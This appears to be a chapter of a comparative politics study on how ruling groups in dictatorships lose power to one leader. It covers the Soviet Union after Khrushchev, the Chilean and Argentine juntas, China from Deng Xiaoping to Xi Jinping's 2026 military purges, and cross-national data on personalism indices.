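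Khrushchev's removal shows that he did not have one-person rule in 1964. He may have had it a few years earlier and then lost it, but nobody is known to have tried to remove him between 1958 and 1963, so we cannot tell whether an attempt would have failed. Even in 1964 his colleagues could not simply outvote him on a policy they disliked, and they needed months of secret preparation and the KGB's help to remove him. He was therefore well above a first among equals. But Stalin's colleagues never managed even to organise such a plot, and on the available evidence Khrushchev is better described as dominant than as a sole ruler.

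The Central Committee ruled in October 1964 that nobody could again be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became First Secretary and Alexei Kosygin premier, and in 1965 Nikolai Podgorny became head of state. No later Soviet party leader held the premiership. But the rule did not cover the post of head of state, so Brezhnev could take it from Podgorny in 1977. By then Kosygin had also lost influence, largely because officials disliked his economic reforms. Brezhnev still consulted the Politburo before answering unexpected proposals, and he left most officials in their jobs. He stayed in office until he died in 1982.

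## The juntas of Chile and Argentina, 1973 to 1990

When Argentina's military commanders seized power in March 1976, they ruled that the president could not also sit on the junta that appointed him. The Soviet leaders had taken a similar precaution after removing Khrushchev in 1964, when they barred anyone from heading both the party and the government. Argentina had four presidents in less than eight years of military rule. Chile's commanders, who had seized power in September 1973, did not bar the president from the junta. General Augusto Pinochet soon became president while remaining head of the army, and he kept both posts until March 1990.

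In both countries, the service commanders overthrew a civilian president, closed Congress and went on to have thousands of people killed. Argentina's junta consisted of the heads of the army, navy and air force, and Chile's also included the head of the national police.

### The end of rotation in Chile

Pinochet had commanded the army for less than three weeks when the coup took place. He chaired the junta first and told reporters that Admiral José Merino, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and General César Mendoza of the police would each take a turn. Their gentlemen's agreement to rotate never took effect. In June 1974, Decree Law 527 gave executive power to Pinochet as "Supreme Chief of the Nation". Another decree in December made him president.

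The same rules also limited Pinochet. Chile's army, navy and air force had always been separate, with no common superior, so their commanders needed rules to regulate power among themselves almost at once, as Barros explains in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*. Under the rules of 1974 and 1975, the junta made the laws by unanimous agreement. Pinochet could govern from day to day, but he could not change the law if any of the other three members objected.

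Leigh objected most often. In July 1978, after he told an Italian newspaper that Chile should set a timetable for the return to civilian rule, Pinochet dismissed him with the support of Merino and Mendoza. Most of the air force's other generals left too. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, Merino and Mendoza would have protected Leigh, because Pinochet could turn on them next. But Pinochet never removed Merino, who stayed on the junta until March 1990.

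Leigh's successor, General Fernando Matthei, took over his seat and vote, so the junta did not shrink. Pinochet had removed a difficult colleague but still needed the air force's consent to pass a law.

### What the minutes show

Most scholars have described Pinochet's Chile as a clear case of one-man rule. In their account, he took over the presidency, reduced the junta to approving his decisions, and used promotions and retirements to end the careers of possible rivals. Barros began his research with the same view but changed his mind as he read the regime's own records.

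Barros's most important sources were word-for-word transcripts of the Chilean junta's meetings from 1973 to 1990, which many people doubted existed. A retired officer who had a set at home lent it to him one year's minutes at a time, and for three months they met every few days at a car park in Santiago to exchange them. Barros later found that the Library of Congress also had a copy.

In his chapter *Constitutionalization without Transition*, Barros writes that the most serious dispute over the Chilean junta's structure began by accident. In 1976 the junta issued some partial constitutional acts, mainly to placate foreign critics, and these set off an argument about how long the military should rule and through what institutions. Pinochet tried to take both executive and legislative power for himself, but the navy and air force commanders stopped him. The constitution of 1980 settled the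 dispute by leaving the junta as it was.

The new constitution gave Pinochet an eight-year presidential term with great personal powers and left the junta to make laws (Garretón, 1983, *Modelo y proyecto político del régimen militar chileno*). From outside, it looked like a victory for him. Barros accepts that it seemed only to prolong Pinochet's rule, but argues that nothing changed because the other commanders had successfully defended their share of power.

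The minutes are strong evidence on this point because they record what the commanders said in private, when they had little reason to stage a disagreement. They are weaker evidence about matters that Pinochet did not have to bring to the junta, such as army appointments. The limits also did not protect ordinary Chileans from the repression. Barros finds that before 1980 no institution could restrain the junta when its members agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people.

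### The night of the plebiscite

The constitution required a plebiscite before Pinochet could serve a second eight-year term. The junta would name a candidate, and voters would accept or reject him. The constitution also created a constitutional court, which had to review the laws that implemented it. In 1985 the court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal must oversee the plebiscite. The junta had to accept the ruling because it could no longer amend the constitution on its own authority.

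On 5 October 1988 about 55 per cent of voters rejected Pinochet. That night, on his way into the presidential palace, Matthei told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won. Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and that they refused.

The unanimity rule does not fully explain the other commanders' refusal. The opposition had done its own count, foreign governments were watching, and the commanders would have shared the blame for annulling the result. They might have refused under any rules. But the rules required Pinochet to ask them. He had removed Leigh ten years earlier with the help of Merino and Mendoza, but this time he had no allies against Matthei.

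Pinochet also kept some of his power after losing. Huneeus notes in *El presidencialismo semi-soberano* that the constitution limited a future president's power to dismiss military commanders, and that Pinochet stayed at the head of the army for eight years after 1990. Weeks describes in *Waiting for Cincinnatus* how Pinochet used those years to make any attack on him look like an attack on the army.

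Pinochet does not quite fit either full collapse or dominance. His colleagues could block his laws, so he never strictly ruled alone. But there is little sign that they could have removed him before 1988, since that would probably have meant fighting the army. Barros concludes that the regime was "not personalist". That conclusion is convincing for legislation and the constitution, but less so for the army and the secret police.

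### Argentina's fourth man

Argentina's officers had far more experience of military government than Chile's. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Argentina* (1980) states that only two governments had completed their terms in the previous fifty years. After a coup in 1966, General Juan Carlos Onganía governed as president with both executive and legislative powers, and the service commanders had little role beyond choosing him. They eventually overthrew him and then his successor.

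The commanders who planned the coup of 1976 wanted to avoid another Onganía. Canelo (2012), in *Los efectos del poder tripartito*, describes the scheme they adopted. The junta ranked above the president and could appoint or dismiss him by unanimous vote. Its members could serve at most three years. The president had to be a retired officer from outside the junta, so the planners called him the "Fourth Man".

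Argentina's commanders divided the rest of the state among the three services. Each service took two of the eight ministries, and civilians got the other two. A legislative committee of nine officers, three from each service, reviewed bills. The junta decided most questions by majority, but all three members or their representatives had to be present. Bonvecchi and Simison (2017), in *Una dictadura sin centro*, explain that this attendance rule kept any two commanders from meeting and deciding without the third.

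Argentina's army still had the largest share of power. In the late 1970s it had about 63 per cent of the military's personnel, compared with 25 per cent for the navy and 12 per cent for the air force. It governed half the provinces, and every president was a general. The first president, Jorge Videla, was an exception to the new rules because he stayed on the junta as army commander. The navy had wanted General Roberto Viola to retire and become the Fourth Man, but the army insisted on Videla.

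Gugliotta (1986), in *The Inner Workings of Dictatorship*, recounts the quarrels that followed. The exception made for Videla ended in 1978, and the junta had to choose a president unanimously. The army insisted on Videla, but the navy would accept anyone except him. Its commander, Admiral Emilio Massera, hoped to be president himself. The junta could not agree, so it called in its senior officers. Twenty-two of them met twice and argued fiercely before Videla won another three years as president, now as a retired officer.

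Viola succeeded Videla as army commander. He wanted to be the next president, so he retired at the end of 1979 and left the army to General Leopoldo Galtieri, who had always supported him and had never made trouble. Like Zinoviev with Stalin, Viola had helped a seemingly harmless ally into the most important post. Galtieri began retiring Viola's favourite generals and promoting his own followers, and he forbade Viola to lobby active-duty officers.

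In October 1980 the junta chose Viola by two votes to one, setting aside its unanimity rule because the navy opposed him. He took office in March 1981. Frantz and Ezrow (2011) say in *The Politics of Dictatorship* that the junta turned against him because he talked to union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. But Galtieri had begun preparing his own position in the army more than a year before Viola took office. On 11 December 1981 the junta dismissed Viola and made Galtieri president. Galtieri kept the army command and his seat on the junta, another exception to the rule that the president should hold neither.

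| President | In office | Commanded the army as president | How he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinochet (Chile) | 1974 to 1990 | Throughout | Lost a plebiscite |
| Videla (Argentina) | 1976 to 1981 | Until 1978 | Completed his term |
| Viola (Argentina) | March to December 1981 | No | Dismissed by the junta |
| Galtieri (Argentina) | 1981 to 1982 | Throughout | Fell after the Falklands defeat |
| Bignone (Argentina) | 1982 to 1983 | No | Handed over to an elected president |

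Separating the offices made the president easy to remove, as the planners had intended. But it also left him without troops, which gave the army commander both the means and a reason to overthrow him.

### One service on its own

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and surrendered to Britain in June. Galtieri lost power within days. The navy and air force proposed a civilian president, though the navy would also have accepted a retired officer as its second choice. The army appointed a retired general, Reynaldo Bignone, without their agreement. The navy then withdrew from the government, and the air force gave up its political role, though its commander kept his seat on the junta for defence matters. Officials of both services resigned from posts throughout the state.

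Argentina's army had been strong enough to expel the navy and air force since 1976, but it governed without them only when the regime was already collapsing. Acemoglu and colleagues' model would predict an earlier expulsion, partly because it treats each member as a single actor. Four powerful corps commanders led most of Argentina's soldiers, and Videla consulted them constantly. He could not have counted on them all to obey an order to attack the navy.

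A revised statute of September 1982 allowed the army commander alone to appoint and dismiss the president. On paper this was close to one-person rule, but by then the military government had little power left. The junta had met again that month with all three services, civilians held nine of the ten ministries, and the army had promised to hand over power by early 1984. Shared rule in Argentina ended in December 1983, when an elected president replaced the junta.

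### Deadlock and rivalry

Argentina's arrangement prevented any general from becoming another Pinochet, but it made the country hard to govern. Bonvecchi and Simison, who call the regime a "dictatorship without a centre", studied the files of the nine-officer legislative committee, which cover nearly every bill of the period. They found that 23 per cent of the government's bills failed, compared with an average of 8 per cent for dictatorships between 1969 and 1999. The committee also amended most of the important economic bills it approved.

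Some of the bills may have deserved to fail, so the history of the planning ministry is better evidence of waste than the high failure rate. Videla's government created the ministry in 1976, partly to coordinate a state it had just divided in three and partly to satisfy a hard-line general, Ramón Díaz Bessone. Canelo reports that it was to have two secretariats, nine under-secretariats and about 600 staff. Other parts of the government saw it as a "superministry" that would intrude on their responsibilities, and blocked its planning law. Díaz Bessone resigned at the end of 1977, and the next year Videla reduced the ministry to a secretariat.

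Officers also spent much of their time on the succession. According to Gugliotta, they and their civilian colleagues circulated at least eleven plans for the country's political future between late 1976 and early 1978, and abandoned them all. Some of the rivalry was deadly. Videla's ambassador to Venezuela disappeared in Buenos Aires in 1977 during a dispute with the navy-run foreign ministry, and a former diplomat was murdered in 1978 after clashing with the navy.

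Gugliotta goes further and blames much of the chaos of the repression on the division of power. The commanders later testified that they had never discussed the killings in any depth at their weekly meetings and that the services had no system for sharing intelligence. But they were on trial and had reason to deny directing anything together. Canelo describes a national grid of military zones in which the army led and the other services supplied men, which suggests more joint planning than the commanders admitted.

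### Why only one general lasted

The army was the largest service in both countries, so its size alone cannot explain why Pinochet lasted and the Argentine generals did not. His holding both the presidency and the army command cannot explain it either, because Videla held both for more than two years and Galtieri for about six months, and neither became nearly as powerful.

Both juntas required unanimity for their most important decisions, so their written rules don't clearly distinguish the two cases either. Chile's rule was probably easier to keep because a deadlock seldom created an emergency. If the commanders disagreed about a law, the old law stayed in force and Pinochet stayed in office. Argentina's commanders, however, had to choose a president every few years, and they could resolve a deadlock over the choice only by giving in or breaking the unanimity rule. They broke it in 1980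 and again in 1982.

Time in command seems to have mattered a good deal, because a commander builds a following slowly, through promotions. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* that officers can restrain a military ruler when many of them have troops and can credibly threaten to remove him. Pinochet headed the army for the whole dictatorship, so he could choose a generation of generals and had years to make sure that they would not threaten him. In Argentina, the junta controlled military promotions and its members had to leave after three years. Galtieri did a lot in his short time as commander, but Videla and Viola had promoted many of the officers he worked with.

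Pinochet also had better control of intelligence than Argentina's presidents did. The DINA, the secret police set up in 1974, formally served the whole Chilean junta but in practice reported to him. In Argentina, each of the armed forces ran its own intelligence operations, so a president's rivals could watch him too. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since Pinochet replaced the DINA in 1977 and was still able to dismiss Leigh the following year.

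Pinochet controlled the army but not the navy or the air force. When the constitution took effect in 1981, he gave up his seat on the junta, as Argentina's rule would have required, and another general took it for the army. Pinochet lost little power because he still commanded that general and could replace him. He could not so easily replace Merino or Matthei, who had the support of their own services.

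Comparing two cases can rule out simple explanations, such as the idea that a large army or holding two offices at once is enough to produce a ruler like Pinochet. It cannot show which of the remaining differences decided the outcome, because too many occur together. Chile's commanders served longer than Argentina's, its army was more disciplined, and it fought no war, whereas Argentina's army was divided and the country lost a war. Videla was also, by all accounts, a mild man who avoided confrontations with his generals, and a tougher president might have used the same offices very differently.

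Of the differences between Chile and Argentina, the Falklands war is the hardest to discount. Galtieri had combined the presidency with command of the army and a seat on the junta for less than four months when he ordered the invasion. If Argentina had kept the islands, he would have been a national hero with his own men in the key army posts, and the rule separating the presidency from the junta might have lapsed, as Chile's promise of rotation did.

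## China from Deng's collective leadership to Xi Jinping

Mao Zedong led China until he died in September 1976, and for years before that his colleagues had been unable to stop him. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, in which his followers attacked much of the Communist Party's leadership. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in prison. The officials who returned to power afterwards disagreed about many things, but none of them wanted another leader as powerful as Mao. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, became the most powerful of them without ever formally heading the party or the government.

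### What Deng proposed in 1980

In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (1980), Deng told the Politburo that power in China was too concentrated. Party committees decided everything, and a few secretaries decided for the committees, so centralised party leadership often turned into rule by one man. He blamed bad institutions more than Mao. He wanted committees to settle major questions by majority, with the secretary casting one vote like everybody else, and to leave government business to the government. He also wanted to end life tenure, saying that "no leading cadre should hold any office indefinitely."

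The speech also weakened Deng's rival Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, by announcing that Hua would hand over the premiership to Deng's ally Zhao Ziyang. Within a year Hua had also lost the leadership of the party and the army. Deng told an Italian journalist at the time that it was "feudal" for a leader to choose his own successor, though he went on to choose the next four party leaders himself. Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, thinks the remark was aimed mainly at Hua.

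Deng may well have meant what he said about Mao's mistakes. But he also said that his reforms would strengthen the party's leadership, and he proposed no one outside the party to enforce them. Fewsmith considers this the basic flaw, because a leader could ignore a rule once it became inconvenient.

### Rules for the front row, elders behind it

The 1982 constitution limited China's president, who held a mostly ceremonial post, to two consecutive five-year terms. No such limit has applied to the party's general secretary or to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who commands the armed forces. Deng chaired the commission from 1981 to 1989. He ranked only third in the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's inner circle, behind General Secretary Hu Yaobang and an elderly marshal.

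Deng did not rule alone. Chen Yun, who had joined the Politburo fourteen years before him, spoke for the party's conservatives and wanted slower economic reform. Fewsmith describes a system of balances between Deng's and Chen's followers. Zhao Ziyang, the premier, could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, and Hu Yaobang, who ran the party, could not control its Propaganda Department.

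Deng had also planned an advisory commission so that veterans could leave their jobs and still give guidance. The party set one up in 1982, but the most important elders relied on less formal channels. According to Nathan's *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), a secret Politburo resolution of 1987 gave Deng, Chen and Li Xiannian the right to intervene in Politburo decisions. According to The Diplomat's *The End of Senior Politics in China* (2022), the elders had already forced Hu Yaobang to resign early that year for being too soft on student protesters, after several meetings at Deng's house. In 1989 they removed Zhao during the Tiananmen protests and overrode the Politburo to install Jiang Zemin, the party secretary of Shanghai.

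The general secretary therefore had colleagues who could remove him, though many of them held no executive office. Deng dominated this group but still had to fight for his policies. When Jiang ignored his calls to revive economic reform in 1991, Deng toured southern China to campaign for it and came close to replacing him. Jiang gave way after the army publicly backed Deng.

### Retirement ages and separate portfolios

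Jiang grew stronger as the elders died. At the 1997 party congress, the leadership introduced a retirement age of 70 for the Politburo. Jiang was 71 but declared himself a one-time exception. The rule forced out Qiao Shi, a rival on the Standing Committee. Five years later Jiang lowered the limit so that leaders could stay at 67 but had to retire at 68, which removed another opponent, Li Ruihuan. Both rules helped Jiang, but others could also use them later.

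Jiang himself left on schedule in 2002, although he would have preferred his aide Zeng Qinghong to succeed him. Deng had picked Hu Jintao ten years earlier, and Qiao Shi had told senior party members about the choice when Qiao retired. Because so many people knew, Jiang could not easily back out. No written rule required him to follow Deng's choice, but he did so even after Deng's death.

Under Jiang and Hu, members of the Standing Committee divided up the main fields of government. From 2007, for example, He Guoqiang oversaw party discipline and Zhou Yongkang oversaw the police and courts. Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016) describes the general secretary in these years as "first among equals". This was the closest China came to collective leadership, but Hu was probably weaker than "first among equals" suggests. Before stepping down as general secretary, Jiang had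 enlarged the committee from seven to nine members and filled six of the seats with allies. He also remained chairman of the Military Commission until 2004, and Hu never managed to appoint his own followers as its vice-chairmen.

### Xi's first ten years

Xi Jinping became general secretary and chairman of the Military Commission in November 2012. He had not chosen the other members of the Standing Committee, and Fewsmith traces at least three of the seven to Jiang's network.

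The anti-corruption campaign began within a month. On 6 December investigators detained Li Chuncheng, a party official in Sichuan who had worked closely with Zhou Yongkang. In 2014 they investigated Zhou himself and Xu Caihou, a former vice-chairman of the Military Commission, and soon afterwards Guo Boxiong, another former vice-chairman. Until then, Standing Committee members and the commission's vice-chairmen had been safe from prosecution, even after they retired. Zhou and Guo received life sentences, and Xu died before his trial.

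Xi also moved into policy areas that his colleagues had run. He chaired a new National Security Commission and a new group on economic reform, both planned in late 2013, and then several other bodies. Economic policy had traditionally been the premier's job, and the role of Li Keqiang, then premier, shrank. In 2018 the party turned some of these groups into permanent commissions. Xi did not need to dismiss anyone from the Standing Committee, because more of the decisions passed to bodies that he chaired, much as Stalin's Secretariat had settled questions before the Politburo met.

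In October 2016 the Central Committee named Xi the "core" of the leadership, a title that Deng had given Jiang and that Hu never received. At the party congress a year later, only 78 of the 205 full members of the Central Committee kept their seats, compared with about half in a normal year. The anti-corruption campaign had already removed 17, and the previous record was four. For the two previous congresses the party had held straw polls of senior officials about candidates for the top posts, but in 2017 Xi interviewed 57 current and retired leaders instead. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) adds that Xi broke with precedent by not promoting a successor to train for the job.

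In March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi could have given the presidency to a stand-in and kept his other posts, so the change mattered more as a sign that he intended to stay in power than for the powers of the office. In October 2022, at 69, he began a third term as general secretary. His allies took the other six seats on the Standing Committee.

### A military commission of two

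The Central Military Commission began the 2022 term with seven members, Xi and six generals. By the end of October 2025, Li Shangfu, Miao Hua and He Weidong were no longer members. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking officer, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The legislature's standing committee removed both from the state commission on 28 August (Mahmud 2026, *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body*).

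The next day, the official web pages of the party commission and its state counterpart listed only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin as members, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China formaliza la salida de dos altos mandos del órgano dirigente militar* (2026). Zhang Shengmin had become known for investigating other officers. On 29 October a meeting of the Central Committee promoted him to the Politburo (NPR, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, 2026). The meeting announced no new members for the commission, which still had only two at the end of the month (ABC Color, *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi*, 2026).

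The same meeting showed how far the purges had spread. Of the 376 full and alternate members elected in 2022, 279 attended. By the calculation of Neil Thomas, an analyst of Chinese politics, this 74 per cent turnout was the lowest since Mao's time. Some of the absent members may have been ill or dead rather than purged, but Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* puts the number the party disciplined at 34.

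Xi now seems to meet most of the tests for one-person rule. He is the only civilian on the Military Commission and largely decides who fills its empty seats, and no known rival commands troops that Xi cannot reassign. The Central Committee still meets and could in principle dismiss him, as the Soviet Central Committee dismissed Khrushchev. Nobody is known to have tried, so the view that he has moved from contested to established autocracy, in Svolik's terms, remains a judgement.

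The purges can also suggest weakness, since Xi may have trouble getting officials to do what he wants even if they cannot remove him. He kept General Zhang Youxia on in 2022, when Zhang was 72 and well past the normal retirement age, and then removed him. In a speech published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials carried out some orders wrongly or not at all.

### Documents and guesswork

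The text of Deng's speech, the constitution, the dates of party congresses and the committee membership lists are public, but much of the rest is inference. For these years, Chinese leaders have released no meeting records comparable to the minutes of Chile's junta, and the best inside accounts come from people with a stake in them. For instance, the claim that Zhao lacked control over the State Planning Commission comes from Zhao himself.

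The reasons for purges are especially uncertain. The army newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining Xi's authority, but the authorities gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the two had plotted, taken bribes or just disagreed with him. Fewsmith treats the case of Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who fell in 2012, as a failed coup involving Zhou Yongkang. The main evidence is speeches in which Xi accused Bo, Zhou and others of "political conspiracies". Xi had already won by then, and winners of power struggles have often accused the people they defeated of conspiracy.

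Claims about who belongs to whose faction usually rest on careers, such as whether two officials once worked in the same province. Fewsmith found that 46 members of the 2012 Central Committee had significant ties to the Communist Youth League, Hu Jintao's old base, but warned that they were not all loyal to Hu. Nearly all of them had lost their seats by the end of 2017, without visible resistance.

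Analysts sometimes work from even less evidence. UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China's plenum* reports that after the October 2026 meeting, the South China Morning Post identified the probable new heads of several regional commands from the badges on generals' uniforms. This is a sensible way to identify a commander, but it doesn't show why Xi chose him.

### Were there institutions to break?

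Nathan's 2003 article makes the classic case that China had brought its succession struggles under control. He called the handover to Hu the most orderly and rule-bound in modern Chinese history outside Taiwan. Factions still existed, he argued, but they were evenly balanced and had learned from the past. He expected Jiang to give up leadership of the Military Commission in March 2003 and take no further direct part in politics. Jiang stayed in the post another year and a half and remained influential for much longer, so part of the forecast failed well before Xi took over.

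Svolik took a similar view of China in his 2012 book. Fewsmith quotes him as writing that Xi would probably serve no more than two terms and answer to party institutions that balanced two main coalitions. Svolik was wrong, even though his own theory dealt with how dictators escape their allies' control. Many China specialists made the same mistake.

Many writers think that real constraints existed and that Xi destroyed them. The Lowy Institute's *After Xi* says he "dismantled power-sharing norms" that had developed since the 1980s, and Czin (2025) describes him as methodically bending or breaking the rules of the post-Mao period. Fewsmith thinks the rules were weaker than this, and that people mistook a temporary balance between leaders for institutions. Deng ruled without the top post, Jiang wrote age limits that removed his rivals, and Hu held the top post without much power. Torigian makes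 a similar case about Soviet party rules in his work on Khrushchev's rise. He extends it to Deng's victory over Hua, which he attributes more to prestige and manoeuvring than to policy or votes.

Nathan later denied that Xi had broken the institutions, in a debate with Fewsmith published as *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited* (2019). He pointed out that Xi had purged people through the party's existing discipline commission and changed the constitution by the legal procedure. He agreed with Fewsmith that collective leadership had always been a stalemate among powerful people rather than an institution, and that many in the party disliked it. He added that if Xi stayed beyond 2022, it would be a single exception to the age norms, not their collapse.

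The 2022 congress contradicted this last prediction. By then, age no longer decided who stayed, at least at the top. Zhang Youxia stayed on at 72, while Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, neither close to Xi, left at 67 although the norm would have let them serve another term.

Fewsmith is more convincing about the highest posts, but Jiang's departure in 2002 is hard to explain if the rules had no force. Fewsmith says that Jiang had never been more powerful than on the day he stepped down as general secretary. Nathan offered a possible explanation in 2003, writing that the rules held partly because nobody had the supreme power to overturn them. If so, the rules could stop a fairly strong leader from staying in office, but only if other powerful people defended them. Xi's purges removed many of those people before his second term ended.

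### Retired leaders as a restraint

In *When Can Dictators Go It Alone?*, Leber, Carothers and Reichert (2023) argue that a leader's ability to personalise power often depends more on his relationship with the "old guard", the retired leaders and other elites of the outgoing generation, than on his relationship with his current colleagues. Most research on personalisation studies only the leader and those colleagues. They argue that a new leader is less likely to overturn power sharing while the old guard can still oversee him. An earlier conference version, *When Do Dictators Go It Alone?*, tested the idea on 60 changes of leader in authoritarian regimes and on case studies of China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Vietnam.

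Retired leaders have some advantages over serving ones, because a general secretary cannot threaten them with dismissal and their protégés may still hold important posts. PoliSciData summarises a separate study which found that influential former leaders chiefly limit an autocrat's power to appoint and dismiss senior officials. The effect lasts only as long as their influence.

China's successions since Mao fit the argument fairly well.

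| Party leader | In post | Chairman of the Military Commission | How he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Guofeng | 1976 to 1981 | Hua | Deng and other veterans displaced him |
| Hu Yaobang | 1981 to 1987 | Deng | Elders forced him out |
| Zhao Ziyang | 1987 to 1989 | Deng | Elders forced him out |
| Jiang Zemin | 1989 to 2002 | Deng until November 1989, then Jiang | Retired on schedule |
| Hu Jintao | 2002 to 2012 | Jiang until 2004, then Hu | Retired on schedule |
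| Xi Jinping | Since 2012 | Xi | Still in office |

Jiang became the leading figure only after Li Xiannian died and Deng's health failed. Jiang then watched Hu Jintao throughout Hu's two terms. Xi's start was different because Hu gave up the party leadership and the Military Commission together in 2012, which no retiring leader had done before, and Jiang was 86 by then.

But Jiang did not look weak in November 2012, when his associates had just taken several of the top seats. If the old guard could have restrained Xi then, we need to explain why it didn't. Fewsmith plausibly infers that the retired leaders, including Jiang, must have agreed to the case against Zhou Yongkang, since Zhou was too senior for Xi to arrest on his own. The elders may have wanted a stronger leader after the drift of the Hu years and failed to see that the campaign would reach their own followers.

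The argument also fits the 1980s less well than the table suggests. The party elders kept the general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao, from becoming too powerful. But Deng was the leading elder, so this also kept most of the power in his hands.

Jiang died in November 2022. According to Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*, Xi has worked to ban the informal influence that Deng and Jiang exercised in old age, and appears to prefer the security of formal office. He is 73 and has named no successor. Most observers expect him to take a fourth term at the party congress in the second half of 2027. If he dies in office, as Mao did, his successor will have no powerful predecessor watching over him.

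## How often ruling groups end under one person: dictatorships since 1946

A count of how often shared rule collapses has to include little-known leaders such as Sangoulé Lamizana. He was an officer who led Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, for fourteen years until other officers overthrew him. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled a data set of dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It has 4,587 entries, each covering one country in one year, and records when each regime began and when and how it ended.

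In these data, a regime lasts as long as the same group governs by the same basic rules, even if the leader changes. For example, the regime continues when one general on a military council ousts another. Barbara Geddes had earlier given each regime a single label, such as military, party-based or personalist, for its whole duration. Svolik objected that such labels make it hard to tell when a party or military dictatorship turned into a personal one. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) likewise argue that fixed labels hide gradual changes in how leaders exercise power. Studying personalisation therefore requires a measure that can change from year to year.

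### Eight questions about each leader

Geddes, Wright and Frantz later published such a measure. For every year of every dictatorship, they answered eight yes-or-no questions about the leader. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* divides these questions into two groups of four.

| Party and government | Army and police |
|---|---|
| Does access to office depend on loyalty to him? | Does he personally control the security apparatus? |
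| Did he create a new party after taking power? | Does he promote loyal officers or force others to retire? |
| Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Has he created a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself? |
| Is that committee absent or a rubber stamp? | Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? |

An earlier index by the political scientist Jessica Weeks was the proportion of yes answers to a similar list. The newer one uses a two-parameter item response model, a method examiners also use to score tests. It gives the probability of a yes as 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where θ is the leader's underlying level of personal control, *b* is the level at which a yes is as likely as a no, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates weak leaders from strong ones. A yes counts for more on a question with a higher *a*. The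 resulting index runs from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.37.

The index measures personalisation, but no score marks the start of one-person rule. Lee Kuan Yew scored 0 throughout his 25 years leading Singapore, because the coders recorded only loyal appointments in the armed forces. They recorded none of the eight steps in Brezhnev's 18 years, although he outlasted his partners and took the post of head of state from one of them. A leader whose colleagues are content to follow him may not need to take many of these steps.

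### Why the average rises

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda followed 466 leaders from 1950 to 2010. On average, the index rises fastest in a leader's first years and flattens after about twenty years. New leaders have more control over the security forces than over the party and government, which fits the idea that they secure the army first. But control of both rises in parallel for the first twenty years, so this is only a tendency. In both areas, the most common first step is to appoint loyal people, and more than four in five of the leaders who began this way did so within a year of taking office.

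The later part of the curve covers only leaders who lasted unusually long. The average leader lasted 8.81 years and the median leader only five, so most had gone long before the curve flattened. If weak leaders fall early, the average score rises even when nobody gains power. Suppose that five leaders score 0.2 and last three years, while another five score 0.6 and last twenty. The average score is 0.4 for the first three years and 0.6 after that, although no leader's score has changed. The recorded steps show that many leaders did gain power, but the curve exaggerates how much a typical one gained.

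The same problem affects the chapter's most striking result, which concerns purges of officers. The seven leaders who began with a purge and took no other military step at the same time lasted 3.7 years on average. Another 29 took some other step first, purged about six years later and lasted 16 years on average. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges have been more effective as a second move. But a leader can purge officers six years after his first step only if he has already survived that long. After their purges, the 29 had about ten more years in office on average. That is still longer than 3.7 years, but the gap is much smaller, and the 3.7-year average is based on only seven leaders.

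The chapter's tables also show roughly how far leaders got. Of the 466 leaders, 113 took none of the four military steps and 131 took only one, so just over half took fewer than two. On the party side, 231 took no steps and 153 took one, together 82 per cent of leaders. Only 93 took no step of either kind. Excluding Brezhnev and Lamizana, they lasted an average of 2.7 years, so most may have left office before they could take any. Attempts to gain personal control were therefore very common, but most leaders did not get far before they left office.

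### How leaders lose office

Svolik's data on leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008 suggest that many leaders could still be removed. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, he found that about two-thirds of the changes broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. These figures do not separate leaders removed by their own colleagues from those overthrown by outsiders, such as Kérékou in Dahomey.

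Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, explain why a ruler might accept a council or legislature that limits him. In their model, only the ruler knows how much money the government has. When he pays his allies nothing and blames a bad year, they can't tell whether he is lying, so they have to consider rebelling every time. A council that reviews the accounts would prevent these needless crises. But the ruler keeps the agreement only because his allies could overthrow him if he broke it.

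Whether a ruler shares the spoils as agreed depends heavily on the threat of rebellion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that three years in five are good and that the allies get 40 per cent of the spoils in a good year. If a rebellion would succeed half the time, a ruler without a council shares as agreed only if he values next year's spoils at 80 per cent or more of this year's. With a council, 69 per cent is enough. If a rebellion would succeed only one time in ten, the thresholds rise to 95 per cent without a council and 92 per cent with one, and few rulers are patient enough to meet either.

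The Soviet Politburo's formal rules, for example, hardly changed when Stalin became too strong to remove, but he decided who came to meetings and what they discussed. From 1950 to 1952, his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow. The other leaders met without him about forty times a year, as a bureau of the government, and worked through committees with fixed members and agendas. The rules they followed became a basis for collective leadership after his death.

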